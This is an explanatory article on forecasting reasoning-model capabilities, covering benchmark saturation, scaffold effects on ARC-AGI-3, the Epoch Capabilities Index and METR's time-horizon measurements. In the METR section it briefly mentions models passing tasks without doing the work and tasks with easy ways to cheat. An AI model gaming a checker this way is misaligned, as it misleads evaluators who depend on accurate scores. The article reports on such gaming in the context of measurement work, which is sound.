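# Forecasting the capabilities of the next reasoning model, and why observers disagree about the present ones

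## Reasoning models, their releases and the scores they get

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others followed, and nearly every leading model since early 2025 has been a reasoning model. Companies now release a stronger one every few weeks or months, each time with a set of test scores. Forecasters use those scores to estimate how strong the next model will be, and critics and enthusiasts cite them when they argue about the present ones.

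### What changed with o1

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. They then tune it on sample answers and people's ratings until it behaves like an assistant. This was most of the training for models of the generation before o1, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began answering immediately. Users could ask these models to show their working, which often helped, but the training had done little to make that working lead to correct answers.

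Reasoning models go through a further stage of training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then adjusts the network to make the chains of steps that led to right answers more likely. Nobody has to write out the steps for the model. Over many rounds, the chains grow longer and come to include second approaches, checks and corrections. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, says in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the leading companies have put increasing weight on this stage. It works most directly where answers are easy to check automatically, which is why Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models,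 expects the newest models to do best in "verifiable domains".

The other change is that a reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens of private working before it replies to a question, which uses computation. Companies therefore sell the same model with an effort setting, which controls how much computation it may use on one answer. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has five settings (low, medium, high, xhigh and max) and runs at "high" unless the user changes it. More effort usually raises a model's score, but with diminishing returns. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a single model's score curve typically flattens as its thinking time grows.

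### One model, many scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. A benchmark score depends on the tester's whole setup as well as on the model.

The clearest current case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people who completed the same level. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at six effort settings under two scaffolds. A scaffold (many testers call it a harness) is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. These are the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

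| Effort setting | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. The scaffold mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra did better in the right-hand column with no reasoning effort than in the left-hand column at maximum effort. The max setting was the cheapest to run under both scaffolds. It cost about $26,000 under the standard one and $17,000 under the other, against roughly $50,000 and $23,000 with no reasoning effort, probably because a model that works a game out sooner needs fewer turns to finish it.

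The two scaffolds differ in what the model retains between moves. Under the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI had criticized the official scaffold of the time in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That scaffold discarded the private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

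ARC Prize now publishes both scores on the grounds that they measure different things, so the higher one should not be taken as the true one. The standard scaffold compares models from different companies through one minimal interface, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected a comparison that the technology site had itself printed, of 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard scaffold, where Astra's best was 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

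The gap has not closed since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) covers the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% under the standard scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard scaffold with 81.2%.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, scaffold and effort setting. It can be as simple as a short message. For one coding benchmark, OpenAI told Astra to avoid needless test files and to follow the conventions of the existing code. Elicitation can also change the task. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold where it could execute code, and Astra wrote maze solvers and board parsers. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

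Testers also have to decide how to handle refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused requests that its safety filter had flagged, and testers could either count the refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead, in which case the score partly reflects the older model's performance. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the older model stepped in on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in the main index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

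Careful testers report the test conditions along with the score. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 67 on a coding index "in Codex", OpenAI's own scaffold, and compares it with Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code, so each score is for a model and scaffold together. Companies' launch pages tend to show the highest scores. Those in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, are the maximum at any effort setting, and some come from the company's research environment. A customer who uses the default setting may well get worse results than the announcement reports.

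### How a benchmark wears out

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 the best score was about 5%. The climb after that was steep. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10%. By June OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stood at about 75% and Claude Fable 5 at 88%, all on Epoch's standard scaffold at maximum effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. (Epoch revised the problem set along the way, so the 5% and the 97.6% come from slightly different versions. No revision of that sort explains a gap of more than ninety points.)

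When Astra scores 97.6% on a benchmark, the next model can gain at most 2.4 points on it, however much better it is. Such a benchmark is saturated, which means the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.

Six recent models in OpenAI's launch table look nearly interchangeable on one benchmark but differ widely on another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they score between 92.6% and 96.0%, and Google's small, fast Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than Claude Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks on the command line, they score between 19.1% and 57.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash comes last with well under half of Fable 5's score.

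Benchmarks are also uninformative when scores are near zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models, both released in April 2026, and that difference is too small to mean much. Less than five months after their release, Astra had saturated the test under one scaffold and passed 60% under the other. A benchmark is useful to forecasters mainly while scores are in the middle of the range, and models can now pass through the middle in less time than it takes to build a replacement.

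### The releases that set records

Any single benchmark eventually stops distinguishing new models, so the chronology below uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The chronology lists the reasoning models that scored higher than any released before them. The rows down to Claude Fable 5 come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Release date | Model | Company |
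|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI |
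| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |

The later rows come from separate reports. Artificial Analysis (2026) dates Fable 5.1 to 1 September. Two days later, GPT-6 Astra took first place, with Fable 5.1 second and GPT-5.6 Sol third (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Claude Opus 5.5 had drawn level with Astra by 23 October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), but it has no row because a tie is not a record. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) notes that the two November models share the top of the index.

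From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 there were 12 new records in 635 days, or one every 53 days on average. The gaps ranged from 16 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3) to 104 days (o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro). After Claude Fable 5, the frontier, meaning the best score of any released model, did not rise for 84 days. Because the gaps vary so much, the average gives a rough sense of pace but is a poor way to guess the date of a new record.

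New records are much rarer than new models. During that 84-day pause, companies released about twenty other models in Epoch's table, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and none set a new record. Forecasting the next model is therefore different from forecasting the next record, and a forecaster who doesn't say which they mean can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Here, "release" means the date on which a company makes a model available to outside users, but companies often do this in stages. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "over the coming days".

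### Models that outsiders cannot use

Companies finish a model, test it and use it internally before its release date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published at launch, has a section on Astra's internal deployment. OpenAI wrote that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by launch day. Some models never reach the public. Anthropic did not publicly release Claude Mythos 5, so independent testers could not evaluate it.

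Insiders and outsiders who disagree about "current AI" are therefore often describing different systems, and the gap in capability can be large. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and Astra scored 64.6%. In the last weeks before Astra's launch, an OpenAI employee could form an opinion from using Astra, while a customer had only GPT-5.6 Sol.

Early access spreads the problem beyond company staff, since companies choose who gets it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that enthusiasts had seen the model in advance and sceptics had not. His complaint is fair for first impressions, because the people who write them are not a random sample. It matters less once anyone can run the tests, which took days for Astra but never happens for a model like Mythos 5.

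### Two separate questions

Readers can check a forecast of the next model's score against the actual result some weeks or months later, if the forecaster names the benchmark, its version, the scaffold and the effort setting.

Observers can agree on every score and still disagree about what the present models can do. Marcus did not dispute Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. He called the model impressive, but wrote that the key unknown was how robust the ability behind the score is, since he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize saw a "step-function change" in the same result, but declined to call it proof of general intelligence because the benchmark's games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. Forecasting the score exactly would not have settled how robust or general the model's ability is.

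## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Few benchmarks can measure the gap between them, because few put both models in the middle of the range, where scores are informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives two extreme examples. GPT and GPT-2, OpenAI's early language models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much stronger. Both o1 and o3 would probably get close to full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Often two models also have no benchmark in common, so their scores can't be compared directly.

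The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by using overlaps in the tests that models have taken. If a 2024 model and a 2025 model took the same easy test, and the 2025 model and a 2026 model took the same hard one, the 2025 model links the other two. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index does this for 41 benchmarks at once. The index ranks Google's models, but Google DeepMind paid for the research behind it, and two Google DeepMind employees co-wrote the paper. Epoch owns the index and publishes the code.

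### The formula

Ho and colleagues describe every AI model with one number and every benchmark with two. The score they expect a model to get on a benchmark is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
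- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

When capability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and the expected score is 50%. The curve flattens near 0% far below that point and near 100% far above it, so the formula accounts for saturation.

The researchers estimated the difficulties, capabilities and slopes together from 1,324 scores. These scores came from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and covered less than a fifth of the possible pairings. Every capability and difficulty started at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusted them all to minimize the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This produced 253 estimates, without using release dates or training budgets.

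Epoch changed the fitting method in November 2026 but kept the formula. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the change was made to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. Least squares gives only one best value for each model's capability, while the Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values, and Epoch publishes their average with a 90% interval around it. The new method also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, since some produce more erratic scores than others.

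Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. The expected scores stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of those values are doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value on the scale is relative to those two.

### An example with three models

In an example with invented scores, models A and B are the two fixed points, at 130 and 150, and a third model, C, took only one of two tests.

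| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (130) | 50% | 5% |
| Model B (150) | 88% | 50% |
| Model C | not taken | 82% |

A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals A's capability, 130. B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 150. The other two scores give the slopes, because the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), equals slope × (capability − difficulty). B's 88% on the easy benchmark becomes 1.99, and B is 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty, so the slope is 1.99 / 20, or about 0.10. A's 5% on the hard benchmark becomes −2.94, and A is 20 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so the slope is 0.147.

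C's 82% on the hard benchmark becomes 1.52. Dividing by 0.147 puts C 10.3 points above that benchmark's difficulty, at 160.3. The formula also gives C a likely score of 95% on the easy benchmark, which C never took. Real data contain many more scores than unknowns, and no set of values matches every score exactly, so the routine has to find the values that fit best overall.

C's position is fragile because it depends on one score. A better scaffold that raised that score from 82% to 90% would move C from 160 to 165. The position would be even more sensitive to a score near the ceiling. If C had taken only the easy benchmark, a rise from 95% to 97% would also have moved it about 5 points.

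This is why Epoch leaves out models with few test results. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now sets a stricter rule, requiring at least four of a model's scores to fall between 10% and 90%. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. The rule could become a problem for the strongest models, which may have saturated most of the tests run on them. Epoch also omits benchmarks that rank models by head-to-head votes, because the formula needs a score between 0 and 1.

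The Bayesian method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters 99.9% instead. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. The objection is plausible on the mathematics alone, because the probability curve that Epoch now uses for scores depends on the logarithm of the distance from 100%, which puts 99% and 99.9% far apart. Strong models get most of the perfect scores, so the problem is likely to be greatest at the top of the index.

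### What a point is worth

The formula converts an index score, which has no meaning by itself, back into benchmark scores. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the original ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
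| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near the middle of the curve, one index point corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper slope separates models of similar ability better, but the benchmark saturates sooner. With these slopes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score about 4% on ARC-AGI and Claude Fable 5 about 97%, at the two flat ends of the curve. WeirdML could measure both models, at roughly 23% and 80%, but two models released a month apart would be hard to distinguish on it.

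Epoch AI calls the scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on the S-curve being the right shape. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was about as good, so the data do not establish which shape is right. The order of the models is therefore more certain than the distances between them. Equal steps on the index also need not match equal steps on other measures. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

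### The record scores and their error

These are the reasoning models that set records up to Claude Fable 5, with the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, before the method changed.

| Model | Score | 90% interval | Step from previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 |
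| o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed point | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 |

The median step between records is about 2.2 points, or roughly two months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Most of the intervals extend 2 to 3 points either way, so the typical step is about as large as the margin of error. Of the twelve new records, only o1 has an interval wholly above that of the previous record.

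If the errors of two successive record-holders were independent, and each interval ran 2.5 points either way, a lead of 2.2 points would leave about a 15% chance that the newer model was no better. A typical new record is therefore probably a real advance, but the intervals seldom prove it. The advance is clear over several records, since Gemini 3 Pro's interval ends at 155.1 and that of GPT-5.4 Pro, three records later, starts at 156.1.

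The same error makes it hard to tell a record from a near miss. Claude Opus 5 came out six weeks after Claude Fable 5 and scored 161.6, with an interval from 158.9 to 164.7. It did not set a record, but on these figures it could easily be the stronger of the two models.

The intervals also widen with distance from the fixed points. GPT-5 Pro, just above 150, has an interval 3.6 points wide, while Claude Fable 5's is 6.4 points wide. At the bottom of the table, StableLM, an early open model with a score of 54, has an interval from 33 to 72. No fixed point lies above 150, so Epoch has to extend the scale upwards from the two it has, and any error in the spacing grows as scores rise.

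That kind of error shifts the scores of neighbouring models in the same direction. If the scale is too stretched above 150, it is too stretched for all of them, so the gap between two models is better known than their separate intervals suggest. The Bayesian method can estimate the gap directly. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 and a 72% probability for Claude Opus 5.5. A few weeks earlier, Astra had been 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 and level with Opus 5.5. So a lead of about 3 points can be nearly certain, even when the separate intervals are as wide as those in the table. These probabilities are a better guide than overlapping intervals for judging whether one release beat another.

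### Why a published score can change

Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 after its release in September 2026, and Mantell and Stewart gave it 169 on 23 October. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart gave the same score of 169 in their newsletter of 11 November, which also announced the switch to a Bayesian method. The switch does not explain the increase, because the October score used the old method. Among models stronger than GPT-4, the switch moved scores by only about 1 point on average.

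That leaves new data as the likely cause. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can change even when nobody has retested that model. In the example with three models, suppose a tester corrects model A's score on the hard benchmark from 5% to 8%. The slope of that benchmark falls from 0.147 to 0.122, and model C rises from 160.3 to 162.4, although its own result is still 82%.

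Stretching at the upper end of the scale probably explains part of Astra's rise. Claude Fable 5.1 also rose over the same weeks, from 164 to 166, which is consistent with this explanation. Further test results for Astra may account for the rest, but the published scores alone do not show how much each contributed.

Anyone comparing scores therefore has to check their vintage, the version of the index Epoch used to compute them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which is 5 points above Astra's score from the same month but 8 above Astra's September score. The extra 3 points come from revision. Since the median step between records is only 2.2 points, a 3-point revision can decide whether a forecast of the next record counts as right. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting the gap between two models in a single vintage.

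### Separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch also computes indices for single domains, and these can reverse the order of two models. These are the September figures from Lee:

| | General index | Software index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. Its lead on the general index hid the fact that it trailed the second-place model in software engineering, so a programmer choosing between the two in September had some reason to prefer the second-place model.

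Epoch scales each domain index to match the general one, so Astra's mathematics score of 170 means that it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170. The score does not mean that Astra is better at mathematics than at software in any absolute sense, because the two skills have no common unit.

A domain score rests on less evidence than a general one. Epoch requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on only two benchmarks in the domain. The mathematics and software indices use subsets of the general index's benchmarks, so their errors are probably larger, and a 3-point gap in them deserves more caution. The cybersecurity index uses many tests that are not in the general index. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra shared the lead on it with 171, and Mantell and Stewart warned that some of the scores came from only a few tests.

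### Objections to the index

Developers choose which results to publish and have an incentive to leave out bad ones. Epoch accepts that an index built only on their reports could be biased. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which publish them whether they are good or bad. This reduces the problem, but developers' own reports remain in the data, particularly for older benchmarks. Results from outside Epoch also generally come from different scaffolds, which can change a score a lot.

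A developer can also train a model towards the benchmarks, so its scores rise faster than its general ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this and for selective reporting together. They estimated each model's capability from nine benchmarks on which at least one large developer had published a result, then again from ten on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to keep the two groups about equally hard. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time, so the result was not statistically significant.

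The test found no clear sign of inflation, but it could not have ruled out inflation of 0.12 units. The paper puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5, on its high effort setting, at 2.65, a gap of 0.84 units, which is 20 points on the index. By that conversion, 0.12 units is nearly 3 index points, more than the median step between records. If all developers inflate their scores equally, comparisons between their models remain valid. But Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, train towards benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the closed ones.

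A study of AI prices suggests that leaked test questions would distort the distances between models more than their ranking. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 4,605 benchmark scores to build a separate scale of model quality with the same basic design as Epoch's, and measured how fast prices were falling for a given quality. He then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, which means that test questions may have leaked into the training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 where 1 would be perfect. The distances between them changed enough to move his estimate of the yearly price fall, which was 0.73 log points, by 0.49. A stable ranking is enough for a leaderboard, but it does little to support a forecast of how far ahead the next model will be, because that depends on the distances.

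The most basic objection to a single scale is that one number cannot describe a set of uneven abilities. Ho and colleagues accept this, but defend the scale as a simplification that works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, their formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. On GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The paper also cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found that two numbers account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to general capability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

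Progress from one model to its successor can also be uneven. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026) on long office tasks, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol overall and on quality of analysis but did worse on presentation, where Sol still led all other models. Epoch's domain indices partly answer the objection, but they cover only fields with enough benchmarks, and none covers presentation.

The choice of benchmarks also matters because it determines what "general" means. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The method also doesn't correct for duplicates, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding information about the models. In practice, the estimates were fairly robust to the selection. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the estimated yearly rise in frontier capability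 stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases, with a central value of 0.54. But dropping benchmarks at random cannot correct for skills that no benchmark in the set measures. When Hong tested the top two models on the index on real tasks from Epoch's own work, neither met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

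## Measuring models by the length of task they can finish

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, scores models by the working time of a skilled person, a more familiar unit than the points of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that working time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR's first measurement of GPT-5, in August 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% chance of success and 25 minutes for an 80% chance (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's plot of horizons against release dates the most famous chart in AI.

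### From timed tasks to a score

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a person a few seconds. The longest in the set that METR used until the autumn of 2026 take about 30 hours. One eight-hour task that Lee describes is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor, without losing any functions. Every task is self-contained, with full instructions and a scoring program that passes or fails the result.

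METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, with generally the same instructions and tools as the models. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

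As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, staff then choose a scaffold by trying out several on a small practice set of tasks, and run the model six times on each task in the main set, within limits on time and tokens. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model passed without doing the work, and METR corrects those scores. Testing takes at least one or two weeks, so a horizon usually comes out well after the model's release, and some models never get one. In May 2026, METR had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

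### The curve and its two points

The last step is to fit a curve of success against human time. METR uses a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

- p is the probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the human time for the task.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how fast the odds of success fall with each doubling of task length.

This is the same S-curve that Epoch AI uses, with log₂ h in place of capability and log₂ t in place of difficulty. Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR sets it beforehand from the human times, which is why METR's results come in hours. METR then picks the h and β that make the model's passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from a family of similar ones, so that a dozen variants of one problem can't dominate the result.

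At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. So the 80% horizon lies 1.386 / β doublings below the 50% horizon:

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.386 / β)

GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes is 5.48 times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which is 2.45 doublings. Its slope is therefore 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.57 per doubling. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which makes the same slope about 0.8. The horizons are the same either way.) With the slope known, the formula gives GPT-5's expected success at any length:

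| Human time for the task | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of about two hours should complete roughly one in four eight-hour tasks and fail one in sixteen five-minute tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks tends to pass some of them every time and fail others every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 consistently passed about a third, consistently failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. A user whose model fails at a task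 therefore has less reason to try again than the 50% figure suggests.

The 80% horizon is the weaker of the two measurements. METR fits the whole curve with only two parameters, so results at one end affect the fit at the other. One of the original paper's main authors points out in a note for METR on the measure's limits (2026) that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at long tasks, because the extra passes flatten the curve. The 50% horizon can also fall when results improve. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

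In the same note, METR tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A critical reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, puts the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude. METR also found that one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so it adds no information about the model beyond the 50% horizon. This is a problem for forecasts of the 80% horizon, such as the one made by an expert panel.

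### Three sets of tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 paper that introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon followed a similar trend but was about five times shorter, close to the ratio of 5.5 later found for GPT-5.

In January 2026 METR replaced the original 170 tasks with a set of 228, which it called version 1.1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* lists 73 additions, 15 removals and 53 revisions, mostly to tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software, which made little difference, and rescored 14 of its 33 models. These are some of the 50% horizons, in minutes:

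| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | 95% interval, 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 | +11% |

None of these models had changed, but the new tasks raised GPT-5's score by as much as the frontier was gaining in about two months, so comparing its old score with another model's new one is seriously misleading. The new scores changed again a few weeks later, on 3 March, when METR removed a term from its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

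Because the old models went down and the new ones went up, the trend became steeper. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 4.0 doublings apart on the original tasks and 5.9 apart on the new ones. The doubling times changed accordingly:

| Models released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

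The top row hardly tests the new tasks, since METR kept the old scores for models from before 2023. The 20-day difference in the bottom row matters because a doubling time of 109 days means tenfold growth in a year, while one of 89 days means seventeenfold. METR thinks the difficulty of the added tasks is probably spread slightly differently from that of the original tasks, and that it is now measuring a slightly different trend. It had no strict rule for which tasks to include, so there is no way to say which trend is right.

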